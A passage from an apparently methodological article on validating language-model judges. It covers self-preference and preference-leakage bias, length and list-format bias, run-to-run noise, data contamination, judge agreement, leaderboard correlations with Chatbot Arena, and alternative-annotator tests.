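Three of the five judges favoured their own provider's systems, but the largest preference in the study was GPT-6 Luna's for Anthropic's systems, at 0.25 above the users' votes. All five judges rated systems by Mistral and Alibaba lower than users did. Choosing a judge from a different company than the systems under test is therefore not enough to avoid bias. Choosing a more capable judge is not enough either. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not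 reduce self-preference and could increase it.

The relationship can also be indirect. Developers often train a new model, called the student, on text written by a larger one. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favour student models related to them, and that this bias is harder to detect than others. A validation study should therefore state which models supplied the training data for each system, where the developers disclose it.

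### Which errors survive averaging

Averaging does not remove a judge's bias toward particular systems. Opus gave Anthropic's systems a win rate 0.10 higher than users did, enough to turn 45% into 55%.

A judge's preference for a style still biases system-level scores when the systems differ in style. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports that researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its choices after they recast answers as comprehensive lists. In a separate test, changes in length reversed 36.6%. Such errors would largely cancel out if every system wrote lists equally often, but a system that habitually writes long lists would gain on every prompt.

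Variation between runs averages out over many summaries. Suppose that repeated runs change a summary's score with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard deviation is then 0.05 for a system's average over 100 summaries and 0.07 for the difference between two systems. This noise is harmless when systems are half a point apart, but it can reorder systems with closer scores, and ten of SummEval's systems lie within 0.09 points of one another on consistency. Averaging several runs of the judge reduces the noise further. A judge's preference for answers in a particular position needs a different remedy. Han and Kim showed each pair of answers in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

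Changing the judge's model version can alter its ranking of systems, no matter how many outputs it scores. In JuStRank's results with Bradley–Terry rankings, moving from Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.1 70B raised the correlation with the human ranking by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the prompt. The largest increase is equivalent to about 87 more pairs of systems in the same order as the human ranking. Other updates might not improve the judge. Providers also retire old models, which can make it impossible to repeat a validation study.

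It is harder to tell whether a judge was trained on SummEval. Fabbri and colleagues released the expert ratings in 2020, so newer models may have learned from them. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) says that exposure to public test collections for search engines could similarly inflate estimates of a judge's performance. A judge that had memorised the ratings would also reproduce the experts' ranking of systems, so averaging each system's scores would not correct the problem. It is unknown how much this affects G-Eval's correlations. The safest check is to collect new ratings for summaries of recent articles and see whether the correlation falls.

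A judge can also become part of the system it evaluates, for example when a developer uses it to pick the best of several drafts. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of one search method. That method would then get a perfect score.

### Agreement between judges

Developers without human ratings often check one judge against another. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a comparison of models on marketing ideas, recommends using judges from several companies and combining their results by majority vote or median rank. This advice makes sense if the judges' errors are independent, an assumption Han and Kim tested.

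In one set of comparisons, three cheaper judges from different companies each picked a winner. All three disagreed with the user's vote in 15.8% of these comparisons, whereas the expected rate would be 3.5% if their disagreements were independent. Part of the excess may come from users who voted for the worse answer, since every competent judge would then disagree with them. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that judges also agree because they share a preference for surface features.

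Adding a second judge improved comparisons between whole systems only when the first judge was poor. On the 23 pairs of systems that users clearly separated, Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 and made the same error, so checking one against the other did not help. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. It ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions of Luna's that Haiku also reached, seven of the remaining eight were right, but 15 of the 23 pairs had no conclusion. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau-b of 0.78 with the users' ranking, below the 0.89 of the best two judges.

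Agreement between two judge models does not show whether they are both right or share an error. Even a small set of human ratings is better evidence than that agreement. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a set to correct the judge's estimates. This correction improved the ranking of systems where the uncorrected verdicts had distorted it.

### Leaderboards validated against human votes

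Automatic leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and Arena Hard rank chatbots with a language model as judge and cite their correlation with a ranking based on human votes as evidence that they work. Length-controlled AlpacaEval has a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena. For normally distributed scores, this corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.88, or one misordered pair in 16.

To save money, these leaderboards compare each system with only one fixed system, the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested this shortcut by also having the judge compare every pair of systems. Single-anchor rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.90 with the judge's full ranking, but only 0.48 with Chatbot Arena's. The shortcut therefore accounts for only a small part of the disagreement with people. The rest comes from the judge, differences between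 the prompts, or noise in the votes.

We can work out the number of systems compared from the printed correlations. The correlations with the full ranking are all whole numbers divided by 231, the number of pairs among 22 systems, and the human ones are whole numbers divided by 210, which fits 21 systems. The next table puts these results beside the others.

| Comparison with Chatbot Arena votes | Systems | Kendall correlation | Misordered pairs |
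|---|---|---|---|
| JuStRank, best judge | 59 | 0.83 | 9% |
| JuStRank, worst judge | 59 | 0.36 | 32% |
| Anchor study, average | 21 | 0.48 | 26% |
| Han and Kim, best two judges | 9 | 0.89 | 6% |
| Han and Kim, median judge | 9 | 0.67 | 17% |
| Han and Kim, worst judge | 9 | 0.17 | 42% |

Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim registered a prediction that the median would exceed 0.8, which the result contradicted. But nine systems make only 36 pairs, so reversing the order of four pairs is enough to lower the correlation from 0.89 to 0.67. Each judge's correlation also fell within the range they would expect if its errors were random, so they could not have detected the preferences for particular providers from the correlation alone.

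How close the systems are in quality matters as much as their number. JuStRank includes pairs in which people chose one system about 80% of the time. Many of the systems in the anchor study were leading models of similar quality, such as o1, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which probably helps to explain its lower correlations. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (*The Progress Illusion*, 2025) object that researchers validate judges under conditions very different from those of model development, and propose testing them on pairs of systems closer in capability. The earlier advice to report close pairs separately applies particularly to leaderboards, because people use them mainly to choose among the top few systems.

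Public votes are also a doubtful substitute for expert judgement. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, found in 2024 that its ranking changed after it controlled for the length and formatting of answers. In Han and Kim's study, the two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. This may be because larger models give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but the study did not test this. If that is the reason, a low correlation with the votes would be evidence in favour of the judge.

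SummEval is another reason for caution, because its crowd workers' ratings were almost unrelated to its experts' ratings. Chatbot Arena votes are a suitable standard for predicting what chatbot users will prefer, but not for testing whether a judge detects factual errors in summaries. Success on general chat also does not carry over to specialised work. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Spearman correlations between judges' rankings and human panels' rankings were typically 0.35 or lower, and changing the judge often reordered the models.

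### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

A judge can also be validated by asking whether it does as well as one of the human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside and treat the others as the standard.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or the excluded annotator comes closer to the others, counting ties for both.
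3. Test whether the annotator's advantage is significantly smaller than an allowance, epsilon, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
4. Repeat for every annotator. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 80% of items, and the judge does at least as well as the annotator on 70%. The annotator's advantage is then 0.10. With an epsilon of 0.15, the judge wins if there are enough items to show that the true advantage is below 0.15. This epsilon is unrelated to the tie threshold of the same name. A larger epsilon makes the test easier to pass, so researchers should fix it before seeing the results.

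The original test requires the same annotators to rate every item, which rarely happens in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of human ratings for each item, replaces one rating with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Across 18 models, five ways of prompting and 20 datasets, judges passed in about half of the cases, and whether they passed depended most on the task.

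Unlike system-level correlation, these tests measure the judge against the reliability of real annotators and do not need many systems. A study with ratings of only four language models cannot establish a system-level correlation but may have hundreds of rated outputs. The result still depends on how the ratings were made. SummEval's experts revised their scores after seeing one another's, which makes them agree more closely and sets a stricter standard for a judge that scored alone.

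Other researchers avoid human ratings by constructing cases with a known answer. *RankJudge* (2026) generates pairs of conversations in which one is unambiguously worse, and uses them to rank 21 judges. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) found that language-model evaluators could fall well short of perfect accuracy when the correct outcome was clear. Such tests can rule out a poor judge, but a judge that passes may still weigh subtler faults differently from experts.

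None of these designs checks how a judge's errors are distributed across systems. Suppose a judge matches SummEval's experts closely on 16 of the 17 systems but overrates the tenth-best so much that it comes first. The error affects only 6% of the summaries, so the judge could still pass a replacement test. At system level, it puts nine pairs in the wrong order, and tau-b falls from 1 to 0.87. The list of misordered pairs would show the same system in all nine. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) makes the converse point that agreement on rankings can hide disagreement on individual labels, and recommends reporting both kinds of agreement.
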